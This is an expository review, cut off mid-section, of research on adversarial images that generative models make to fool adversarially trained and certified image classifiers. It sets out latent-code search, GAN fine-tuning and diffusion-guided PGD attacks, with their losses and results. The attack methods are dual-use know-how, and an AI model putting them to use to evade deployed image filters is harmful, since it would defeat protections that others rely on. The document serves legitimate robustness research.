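# Adversarial images made by generative models, tested against adversarially trained and certified classifiers

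## Lp robustness and images made by generative models

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that someone with full knowledge of a classifier can make it misclassify a picture it previously got right by changing the pixel values very slightly. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Much of the defensive work since then has gone into classifiers that withstand small pixel changes, either because their developers trained them on attacked images or because a mathematical proof rules out that such changes will alter the prediction.

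Since 2018, several papers have claimed that these hardened classifiers still fail on images from generative models, which produce new pictures instead of editing existing ones. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) reported in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that images from generative adversarial networks (GANs) fooled the hardened digit and face classifiers they attacked more than 84% of the time. Later papers have made the same claim for diffusion models, which many current image tools use.

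These results may show that the hardening covers the wrong changes. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. An attacker can put stickers on an existing sign, but can also manufacture a new one in a different font and a smaller size. Drivers would still recognise the new sign, but no list of small pixel edits would include it. Alternatively, some of the generated images may no longer show the intended class, and some evaluations may count successes generously or pick weak targets, in which case the classifiers are better than the headline rates suggest. Both explanations could be partly right, and choosing between them for a given paper depends on exactly what the classifier's developers had guaranteed.

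### The Lp ball

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An Lp norm measures the size of a change δ to that list:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

As p approaches infinity, the Lp distance between two images approaches the largest single change anywhere in the image, called the L-infinity distance. The Lp ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

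The usual CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255 in L-infinity, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. For a pixel with red 120, green 200 and blue 45, this lets red range from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 37 to 53. All 3,072 values in the image can change at once, each in its own direction, but if any one changes by more than 8, the image is outside the ball. An L2 ball instead limits the combined size of the changes. At radius 0.5, the other common CIFAR-10 setting, an attacker can change a single colour value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

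The Lp balls in common use don't closely match how people judge similarity. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the left changes values along the edge of the stroke from black to white, which puts the image far outside any of these balls, though people would still see the same digit.

### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training, the most common defence, replaces ordinary training images with the worst ones the developer can find inside the ball. As an optimisation problem it has a maximisation nested in a minimisation:

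$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights, y is the correct class, and L is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The inner part searches the ball around each training image for the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed image.

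Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at or near the original image, PGD computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back into the ball if it is outside, and repeats. For example, the ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) went through three PGD steps per image in training and 100 in testing. (ImageNet is the standard large image set, with 1,000 classes.) Even three steps roughly quadruple the gradient computation of ordinary training. Rodriguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterising Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, report that they reached over 90% of the performance with 60% of the computation by penalising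 the loss gradient directly.

Adversarial training uses a short search that can miss the worst point in the Lp ball around an image. It therefore provides evidence of robustness but no guarantee, and a better attack could still lower the robustness estimate.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the classifier's prediction on a particular image. The developer computes lower and upper bounds on each class score over all perturbations within that radius. If the lower bound for the predicted class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the prediction cannot change. These bounds are loose, so the classifier may still be robust on an image without a certificate.

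The certified rate is normally the share of test images that a classifier gets right and that also carry a certificate. Song and colleagues attacked two certified defences. One of them, a classifier by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, has a certified rate of 94.2% on MNIST handwritten digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, so no attack within that radius can fool it on more than 5.8% of the images. Song and colleagues list the 5.8% under the heading "certified rate", so readers comparing papers have to check which of the two numbers a column holds.

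On harder images, certified robustness comes with lower accuracy on unmodified images. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes a verified CIFAR-10 model with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at radius 8/255. Standard attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. The model classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images correctly.

A certificate applies only to the neighbourhood of a particular image, and a newly generated image lies in the neighbourhood of no test image. One could compute a new certificate for the generated image, but that would prove only that the prediction is stable, so a classifier may label a generated 3 as an 8 and still have a valid certificate.

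### The oracle and two kinds of adversarial example

To state what robustness leaves out, Song and colleagues define two sets of images. They start with an oracle, o(x), a function that returns the correct class of an image x. In practice the oracle is human judgement. It has a value only on a set O of images that people can recognise as something, so unrecognisable noise falls outside the definitions altogether. The classifier, f(x), returns a class for any image whatever. T is a set of test images with known labels. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

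$$A_p = \{x \in O \mid \exists x' \in T:\ \|x-x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{and}\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$A_u = \{x \in O \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}.$$

An image belongs to the first set if it lies within ε of a correctly classified test image and people still assign it the same class, but the classifier assigns it a different one. An image belongs to the second set if people and the classifier disagree on its class, whether or not it is near a test image.

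Every perturbation-based adversarial example is also an unrestricted one, because the conditions in the first definition end with o(x) ≠ f(x), which is the condition for the second. The reverse does not hold, since a newly drawn 7 that is more than ε from every test image can be an unrestricted adversarial example but not a perturbation-based one. Lp robustness is therefore necessary for full robustness but not sufficient, because a classifier that makes no errors within ε of the test images can still fail elsewhere.

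Lp robustness is necessary only when the ball is small. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey square, and no classifier should give that square the label of every image. The definition avoids this problem by requiring o(x′) = o(x), which excludes from the first set any perturbed image that no longer shows its original class.

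The second set also includes ordinary test photographs that the classifier gets wrong, because any image with o(x) ≠ f(x) counts as an unrestricted adversarial example, even with no attacker involved. Every classifier with imperfect accuracy has many of these, so generated images show a special weakness only if the classifier gets them wrong more often than it does ordinary images.

### How a generator produces a requested class

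A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator takes a list of random numbers z, called the code, and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a score, and it is trained to score real images higher and generated ones lower. The generator is trained to make images that score higher. A conditional GAN also gives the generator a requested class y, so its images have the form g(z, y). Song and colleagues used a variant called AC-GAN, which has an auxiliary classifier that learns to predict the class of both real and generated images. The generator is penalized when this classifier assigns a low probability to the requested class, which pushes the content of the image to match y. After training, a single pass through the generator turns a code into an image. Nearby codes tend to give similar images, and an attacker can search the space of all codes,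 called the latent space.

A diffusion model also starts from random numbers but reaches the picture in many small steps. To train one, developers add random noise of varying strength to real images and fit a network to estimate the noise from the noisy image. To generate an image, the user starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the network's noise estimate, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times until a clean image remains. The network also receives the requested class or a text prompt as input at each step. Most systems strengthen the effect of this input through guidance, which means computing the noise estimate with and without it and pushing the image further in the direction in which the two estimates differ. Many large models do all this in a compressed latent space and decode to pixels only at the end. An attacker can steer the result by intervening in the starting noise or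 at any later step.

Neither method has a step where a person confirms that the image shows what the user asked for, and this separates generated images from perturbed ones. A perturbed image keeps the label that someone gave the original photograph. Researchers have considered it safe to reuse that label without checking the image again, because a shift of at most 8 steps out of 255 is very unlikely to turn a cat into a dog. A generated image has no original. It has only an intended label, the class given to the generator, which matches the oracle label only when the generator produces an image of that class.

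An attack makes the mismatch worse than the generator's ordinary error rate would suggest, because the attacker searches for codes where the classifier's output differs from the intended label. Some of those codes produce a clear 3 that the classifier labels an 8. Others were meant to produce a 3 but produce an 8, which the classifier labels correctly. The search doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and without a human check both count as successes. Song and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to label every image, and the workers rejected some of the intended labels.

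### Where the most robust classifiers stand

RobustBench ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images a classifier labels correctly under attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, some of which use the classifier's gradients. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, RobustBench's introductory page from about 2020, says the maintainers began with L-infinity and L2 because researchers had studied these most, and planned to add other kinds of image change later. The four leaderboard tracks that Bunzel (2026) used in *VanillaBench* are all still Lp tracks.

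As of 2 April 2026, the leader on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity radius 8/255 was a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unmodified images. It was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. The 2018 model of Madry and colleagues, which popularized PGD training, has 44.04% robust accuracy, and a classifier with ordinary training has zero.

The second-placed model's rank depends on the attack used to test it. The model combines the Bartoldson model with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Under AutoAttack it reaches 75.28%, which would put it first, and Bunzel, who relies on AutoAttack figures alone, names it the leader. RobustBench also records a stronger attack adapted to MeanSparse, which lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the Bartoldson model alone.

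The same thing may have happened on ImageNet, where the radius is 4/255. As of July 2026, Bunzel ranks MeanSparse on a Swin-L network (a large image transformer) first, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists the same model at 58.92% robust accuracy. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) lists the previous leader, a plain Swin-L, at 59.56%. The lower MeanSparse figure may also come from an adapted attack, though this is an inference from the CIFAR-10 case. If so, the add-on did not improve robustness here either. The leaderboard's best robust accuracy is roughly 59% to 62%.

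*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, well above every leaderboard entry Bunzel counted. An attack evaluated on a model from the leaderboard may therefore not have been tested against the strongest adversarially trained classifier available.

In Bunzel's comparison, the 30 ImageNet entries are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than the same architectures without adversarial training. Even the MeanSparse Swin-L misclassifies about one unmodified test image in five.

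## Searching a GAN for images that fool robust classifiers

Song and colleagues attack a classifier by searching the latent space of a GAN. They choose a class for the image, such as the digit 3, and draw a random latent code. They then adjust the code by gradient descent until the classifier gives the generated 3 a different label. The attack is white-box because it uses the classifier's gradients.

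The attack uses a separate AC-GAN for each of three datasets: MNIST, the photographed house numbers of SVHN, and the celebrity faces of CelebA, sorted into female and male. Each GAN was trained on all the available images, including the test images, on the assumption that an attacker can collect plenty of pictures, while the classifiers were trained only on the training images. During the attack, the generator's weights stay fixed and only the latent code changes.

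### The loss

Let z be the current code, z⁰ the random code where the search began, y_source the intended label and y_target the wrong label the attacker wants. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms, L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, and the attacker sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The part that does the fooling is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y for image x. The term is about 4.6 when the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 at 90%. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the search uses whichever one currently has the highest probability.

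The next term keeps the code close to its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\}$$

Here ε is a tolerance on each of the m code values, not the pixel radius of an Lp ball. Each value can move up to ε from its starting point without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the extra distance. The starting values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the MNIST tolerance of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. Without this penalty, the search might end at the same picture every time for a given class. A random code usually gives a recognisable picture of the requested class, so staying near one also helps keep the image in that class.

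The constraint is soft, so a few code values can change a lot. With a code of 128 values and a λ₁ of 100, the weight in most of the runs, moving every value by 0.3 adds 20 to the loss, far more than the search could gain by fooling the classifier. Moving a single value by 1.1 adds less than 0.8.

The last term brings in the AC-GAN's auxiliary classifier, c:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

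One term in the search loss is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the intended class. Song and colleagues hypothesise that this classifier's errors are fairly unrelated to the target's, so an image that fools the target but is still classified correctly by the auxiliary classifier probably does show the intended class. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, point out that such an image may still not look realistic to people, so the method needs human evaluation.

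The MNIST searches did not use this safeguard. The appendix gives λ₂ as 0 for every MNIST attack and 100 for every SVHN and CelebA attack. The auxiliary classifier helped to train the MNIST generator, but during the search only the penalty for moving away from the starting code kept an image of a 3 looking like a 3.

The search runs for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the dataset and the target. If the classifier still doesn't give the wrong label at the end, the attacker draws a new starting code and tries again. Every image the procedure returns therefore fools the classifier, and the reported success rate is the share of these images that people assign to the intended class.

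### Adding noise to the generated image

A GAN can't produce every image, so Song and colleagues also tried adding a small pixel change to the generator's output:

$$g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

The search adjusts τ, an array with one entry per pixel value, together with the code. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than ε_attack. The attack uses an ε_attack of 0.03, roughly 8/255, on SVHN and CelebA, and 0.3 on MNIST. The MNIST value is the radius that Madry and colleagues trained their digit classifier to withstand.

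This version includes the older attacks as a special case. If the "generator" is just a lookup table of test images, indexed by the code, and the code is fixed, the attacker can optimise only the noise. The attack is then roughly PGD on a test image. With a real generator, the attacker can both choose the image and change its pixels.

### Searching without gradients

An outside attacker rarely has the target's gradients, and later work searches for codes without them. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves a population of codes. A conditional GAN turns each code into an image, and the target classifier's output on that image determines the code's fitness. Latent-HSJA searches the codes of the StyleGAN2 generator using fewer than 20,000 queries to the classifier.

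*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists the weaknesses of Latent-HSJA. The attack has to find a code for an existing photograph, and the generator reproduces the photograph imperfectly. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from random codes, but their search shares two other weaknesses on the list. The codes reach only a small part of the space of possible images, and a GAN trained on faces is of little use against a classifier of anything else.

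In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) aim to collect a broad sample of a classifier's failures, not just single examples. Their method queries the classifier, fits a statistical model of which inputs fool it, then samples inputs that this model predicts will fool the classifier. They tested it on ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report success rates at least as high as those of other query-based attacks.

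### Results on certified digit classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two certified classifiers, both with an L-infinity radius of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One, from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), is a network with a single hidden layer. It misclassifies 4.2% of unmodified test digits, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proved that its error is at most 35% under any pixel change within the radius.

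The other is a convolutional network that Wong and Kolter (2017) trained in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Their method loosens the network's equations slightly, so that the set of outputs it could produce for images in the ball fits inside a larger set, over which the score bounds are easier to compute. This network misclassifies 1.80% of unmodified digits. PGD raises the error to 4.11%, and the proven limit is 5.82%, so a better attack inside the ball could raise the error only a little further.

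For each classifier, the attack produced 1,000 untargeted images per digit, without added noise. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each image, and the majority vote became its oracle label. The workers saw ten images per page and, for each one, chose a class or clicked "N/A" if the image wasn't legitimate or belonged to no class. As a check, Song and colleagues had workers label ordinary MNIST digits the same way, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels.

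The attack succeeded on 86.6% of the images against the Raghunathan classifier, whose proven error limit is 35.0%, and on 88.8% against the Wong and Kolter classifier, whose proven error limit is 5.8%. The workers did not confirm the intended label on the remaining 13.4% and 11.2% of images, respectively.

Success rates varied a lot by digit. They were only 48.3% and 57.3% for images meant to show a 1, 80.8% and 81.4% for a 7, and between 85.7% and 96.8% for the other eight digits. The 1s lower the overall averages, which would be about 90.8% and 92.3% without them. A likely reason for the low rates on 1s is that a 1 is a single stroke, so there are few ways to change it enough to fool the classifier and still have a 1.

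In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that when the generator and the classifier disagree about an image, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. They consider a random linear map with m inputs and n outputs, whose entries are independent and no larger than K. If every input changes by up to ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change in the outputs is at most

$$\epsilon K m \left(1 + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log 2 + \frac{1}{m}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}}\right)$$

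The limit grows with the number of inputs and shrinks as the number of outputs grows. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, and a classifier has the opposite. For a code of 128 values, an image of 784 pixels and ten classes, the generator's limit is about one eleventh of the classifier's, if the same K applies to both and δ is not tiny. Adjusting the code slightly should therefore change the classifier's scores much more easily than it changes the image.

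The argument is only suggestive. Song and colleagues admit that they have not proved it for non-linear networks and that it rests on strong assumptions. The weights of a trained network, for example, are not independent random numbers. A higher upper limit on how much a classifier's outputs can change also doesn't show that they do change more. The workers' labels are much better evidence, and for the digit 1 they contradict the argument in about half the cases.

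### Results on adversarially trained classifiers

The second set of tests used targeted attacks, with 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong labels. The MNIST tests used the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. For SVHN and CelebA, Song and colleagues adversarially trained their own networks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unmodified images | PGD success | Code search | Code search with noise |
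|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The PGD column shows how well each network withstands the attacks it trained against. Song and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the other columns, since PGD had to stay within a small ball and could aim for any wrong label. The column does show that the SVHN network was not very robust to begin with, since PGD fools it on 59.9% of images. The 84.2% result on SVHN is therefore weaker evidence than the MNIST and CelebA results.

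The added noise had no consistent effect on the success rate, which rose by 7.4 points on SVHN, fell by 4.4 on CelebA and barely changed on MNIST. Noise gives the attacker strictly more freedom, but because the search already continues until the classifier errs, that freedom can affect the published rate only through the workers' judgement of the images. The noise did help the images fool MNIST classifiers that the attack had not targeted.

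All of these tests involve classifying digits or sorting faces into two classes. Song and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected workers to find them less ambiguous than Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, or CIFAR-10. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but the method remains untested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which most work on robust classifiers now uses.

### Why the certificates still hold

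The GAN search's 88.8% success rate is compatible with the classifier's proven error limit of 5.8% because the two figures describe different images. The 5.8% is the share of test images that Wong and Kolter could not certify, and the certificates cover only the balls around test images. Raghunathan and colleagues define an attacker as a function that takes a test image and returns another image in the ball around it. Their guarantee against "any attack" covers every such function, but it doesn't cover a GAN search, which takes no test image.

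A successful generated image almost never lies in a certified ball. Suppose one were within 0.1 of a certified test image of a 3. The certificate guarantees that the classifier would call the generated image a 3, so the attack would succeed only if people called it something else. But no pixel would differ from the test image by more than a tenth of the brightness range, and on MNIST a change that small practically never alters which digit people see. So nearly all the successes come from outside the certified balls, and even a perfect certificate for every test image would not have prevented them.

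Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured how far generated images can fall outside the radii used in work on certified classifiers. They picked ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and computed the distance from each to its nearest training image. The L-infinity distance was about 0.84, compared with a typical radius of about 0.1 for certified digit classifiers. The L2 distance was 3.28, compared with about 1.5. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the digits came from their own GAN rather than the one Song and colleagues used.

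The L-infinity distance is also less significant than it seems, because one pixel changing from nearly black to nearly white is enough to produce it, as happens when a digit shifts sideways. The L2 distance adds up the changes across the whole image, so it is better evidence that these are different drawings.

Wong and Kolter had acknowledged the limit, writing that future work would have to characterise attacks beyond norm bounds. They mentioned glasses made to fool face recognition, as well as simple rotations and shifts. They also proposed a check for new images without a known label, which computes the certificate for the predicted class and flags the image if the certificate fails. The check catches every small perturbation that fools the network on an image it would otherwise have labelled correctly. They note that an image can pass even though the prediction is wrong. Song and colleagues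 don't report how many of their images would pass.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can produce images that pass certification. Its method, the Shadow Attack, makes large but smooth changes to a photograph, mostly lightening and darkening areas without altering the colour balance. The main target was randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and certifies a larger radius the more the copies agree. The attack searches for a change that makes the noisy copies agree on the wrong label.

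On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger average certified radii than natural images at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 versus 0.47. On ImageNet, their average was larger only at the lowest noise level (0.31 versus 0.30), and at the highest level it was 0.64 versus 1.04 for natural images. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates remain technically correct, since each one proves only that the prediction is stable.

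Papers on generated images often claim to "bypass" certified defences. Song and colleagues use the word in their abstract, but add in the text that the original defence is not broken, because the threat model is different. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) also uses it, for images made by adjusting the style and random detail of a generator's output without a norm limit. These attacks don't invalidate the proofs, which don't cover such images. They matter to a defender who expected the certificate to protect against any misleading image, but not to one who relied on it only against small pixel changes.

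### Fine-tuning the generator

Dunn and colleagues continue training the generator with an extra reward for images that the target classifier gets wrong. Afterwards, almost any random code can produce an adversarial image. Each image then takes one pass through the generator, whereas the code search takes hundreds of steps. They report a speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times, not counting the fine-tuning. They also accept unrealistic images as adversarial if the class is recognisable, which is a looser standard than that of Song and colleagues.

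For an untargeted attack the extra loss is

$$l_{\text{untargeted}} = f(\hat{x})_y - \max_{c \ne y} f(\hat{x})_c$$

where x̂ is the generated image, y is its intended label, and f(x̂)_c is the classifier's raw score for class c. The loss is positive while the intended class is ahead and turns negative once another class overtakes it. A targeted attack replaces this with the gap between the best score among the other classes and the score of the chosen wrong class.

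Simply adding this loss to the ordinary GAN loss ruined the training. At each step, Dunn and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two losses, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. For two random directions in a space this large, it would rarely differ from 0 by more than 0.001. When training started from scratch, it drifted towards −1, meaning that the changes that made the images more misleading to the classifier were almost exactly those that made them less realistic.

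They used three remedies together. They began with a GAN that had already learned to make realistic digits, which reduced the conflict considerably. They also replaced the sum of the losses with a product:

$$l_{\text{finetune}} = s(l_{\text{ordinary}}) \cdot s(l_{\text{untargeted}} - \kappa), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function s weakens the push for misclassification once an image already fools the classifier. If the intended class leads by 3 points, s has a slope of 1 and training pushes hard for a misclassification. If another class already leads by 3 points, the slope is only about 0.05, and training can concentrate on realism. The constant κ sets how confident the misclassification should be, and is left at 0.

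Even so, the share of misclassified images rose quickly to almost 100% while the images became visibly unrealistic. They therefore applied the fine-tuning loss on only a random fraction of the steps, called the attack rate, and used the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. The attack rate in their main MNIST experiments was 0.1, so about nine steps in ten served only to restore realism. A higher rate produces more misclassified images but lowers image quality.

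The main target was the certified network by Wong and Kolter. Dunn and colleagues kept only generated digits that the network misclassified, and Mechanical Turk workers confirmed the intended label on 80% of them in the untargeted case, compared with 90% for an ordinary, non-robust network. The robust network made the attack harder, because more of the images that fooled it had lost their intended class. But the gap is only ten points, and the two networks also differ in architecture.

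Workers also tried to pick out the generated digit from among nine real ones. They failed 50% of the time for images aimed at the robust network and 60% of the time for images aimed at the other network. If the images had been perfectly realistic, workers would have failed 90% of the time.

As a baseline, Dunn and colleagues used the same GAN without fine-tuning and kept the few images that the robust network misclassified. Workers confirmed the intended label on only 66% of these. Fine-tuning produced many more misclassified images, and a larger share of them were valid. Still, sampling enough digits from a GAN without any attack will turn up some valid failures, along with many mislabelled images.

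Dunn and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Sharif and colleagues (2019) that worked less well. Its success rate against a leading 2017 classifier on MNIST was 8.34%, which fell to 0.83% when counting only digits that people could probably read.

AT-GAN, the method of Wang and colleagues, also retrains a generator, but its loss penalises the L2 distance between the new generator's image and the image the original generator made from the same code. They report that it had a higher average success rate against adversarially trained classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA than the other methods they compared, including the code search of Song and colleagues.

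Dunn and colleagues object that the L2 penalty keeps the generator close to its original images, which gives it less room to get around a defence against small perturbations. They also object that Wang and colleagues assumed that every image kept its intended class. This assumption matters because workers rejected a fifth of the images in Dunn and colleagues' own experiment.

Dunn and colleagues then fine-tuned BigGAN, a large GAN for ImageNet pictures. Within 40 training steps, the target classifier gave more than 99% of the generated images a label other than the intended one. Making it choose a particular wrong label was harder; around 100 steps typically achieved this for more than 10% of the images. Fine-tuning made the pictures much worse. Their Inception Score, an automatic measure of how clear and varied generated images are, typically fell from 70 to 12, about the level of the best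 GANs in mid-2017.

No workers labelled the ImageNet pictures, so nobody knows how many of the 99% still showed the intended class. The target, ResNet-152, was a pretrained network from the PyTorch library with no adversarial training or certificate. The experiment shows that fine-tuning works on large images, but the evidence that it defeats robust classifiers comes only from MNIST.

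## Steering diffusion models against adversarially trained classifiers

The code search and the fine-tuned GANs beat hardened classifiers only on digits, house numbers and faces. Diffusion models make convincing photographs, and in 2023 researchers began to use them against classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *AdvDiffuser* (ICCV 2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues describe what they believe is the first such attack. It used the target classifiers' gradients, and the targets included some of the top RobustBench models of the time.

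### One step of AdvDiffuser

The attacker needs the target classifier and a pretrained diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class. Usually the attacker also has a photograph with a known label y, but the attack can run without one.

If there is a photograph, the attacker first computes a mask with Grad-CAM, a technique that uses a classifier's gradients to score how much each region of an image counted towards a given class. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, these scores mark the region that the target classifier relied on for the label y. The attack then starts from pure noise and repeats three operations, 100 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 400 times for an ImageNet image:

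1. The diffusion model removes a little noise, guided by the label y, as in ordinary generation.
2. PGD looks for a small change to the result that raises the classifier's loss on y. The change has to stay in an L2 ball of radius ε_t around the denoised image. PGD takes at most one step on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet, and stops as soon as the classifier gives a label other than y.
3. The attacker adds noise to the original photograph until it is as noisy as the current image, and blends the two using the mask.

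With m for the mask, z for the output of PGD and x^obj for the noised photograph, the blend is

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot z$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 0.9 is nine tenths photograph and one tenth generated. If there is no photograph, the mask is zero everywhere and the whole image is new.

The radius ε_t is the amount of noise in the diffusion model's schedule at that step, multiplied by a strength setting (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet). It therefore shrinks as the image gets cleaner and is always smaller than the noise at that step. Chen and colleagues argue that the next denoising step then removes the conspicuous, noise-like part of the adversarial change and leaves the part that looks like image content.

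### Why small steps don't limit the total change

An L2 radius appears in every step, so one might expect the finished image to lie in some larger Lp ball. Suppose the attacker ran the process twice with the same random numbers, once with PGD and once without, and ignored the mask. Let d_t be the difference between the two images at step t, and suppose that denoising step t enlarges a difference by a factor of at most K_t. Then

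$$\|d_{t-1}\| \le K_t \|d_t\| + \epsilon_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|d_0\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} K_s$$

If denoising never enlarged a difference, the limit would be the sum of all 400 radii. If each step enlarged differences by 1%, a change made at the start of an ImageNet run could grow more than fiftyfold by the end. The algorithm does not control how much each step enlarges differences.

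This limit also applies to the distance from an unattacked generated image, whereas Lp robustness is measured by the distance from a photograph. In the last step, the copy of the photograph has no noise left, so the finished image matches the photograph wherever the mask is 1. The diffusion model generates the other pixels, where the mask is 0, from scratch, and they can take any value.

Chen and colleagues' measurements agree with this. AdvDiffuser made smaller changes than the competing attacks by every measure they plotted except L-infinity distance, which they say was never their objective. Its images are thus outside what the target classifiers were trained to withstand, so the low accuracies below don't contradict the leaderboard figures.

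### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues targeted the three highest-ranked models on RobustBench's L2 track at the time, all WideResNet-70-16 networks. Rebuffi and colleagues had trained two of them, one with extra photographs and one with images from a diffusion model. Gowal and colleagues had trained the third. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues targeted two networks by Salman and colleagues, which were then the most robust convolutional models on the leaderboard, and an older network by Engstrom and colleagues. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 randomly selected test images.

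The comparison attack, GA-PGD, won a 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks. It runs PGD with a radius that grows until the attack succeeds, and uses no generative model. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier still classifies correctly. The standard attack uses an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Classifier | Standard attack | GA-PGD | AdvDiffuser |
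|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 0.00 | 1.39 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi, extra photographs | 82.32 | 83.01 | 9.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal | 80.53 | 80.73 | 11.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi, generated images | 80.42 | 80.15 | 11.77 |
| ImageNet | No defence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Salman, WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Salman, ResNet-50 | 34.9 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet | Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 29.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

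The values in the original CIFAR-10 table must be the classifiers' accuracy under attack, although the caption calls them attack success rates. Otherwise, AdvDiffuser would fool an undefended classifier only 0.27% of the time and hardened ones about 10% of the time. The corresponding column in the ImageNet table is headed "Accuracy". The attack therefore failed on about one image in ten for each hardened CIFAR-10 model, so the abstract's claim of near 100% success against the most robust models holds only for ImageNet.

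On ImageNet, GA-PGD alone cut the hardened classifiers' accuracy to between 1.0% and 5.6%. Most of the drop therefore comes from these classifiers failing on changes larger than the ones they trained on, which an attacker can make without a diffusion model. AdvDiffuser mainly improved image quality. LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features, was 0.05 for its images against all three hardened models, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for GA-PGD.

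On CIFAR-10 the diffusion model seems to matter much more, but GA-PGD did no better than the standard attack at radius 0.5. GA-PGD's radius probably stayed near 0.5, which would make GA-PGD a weak comparison.

### Faces made from scratch

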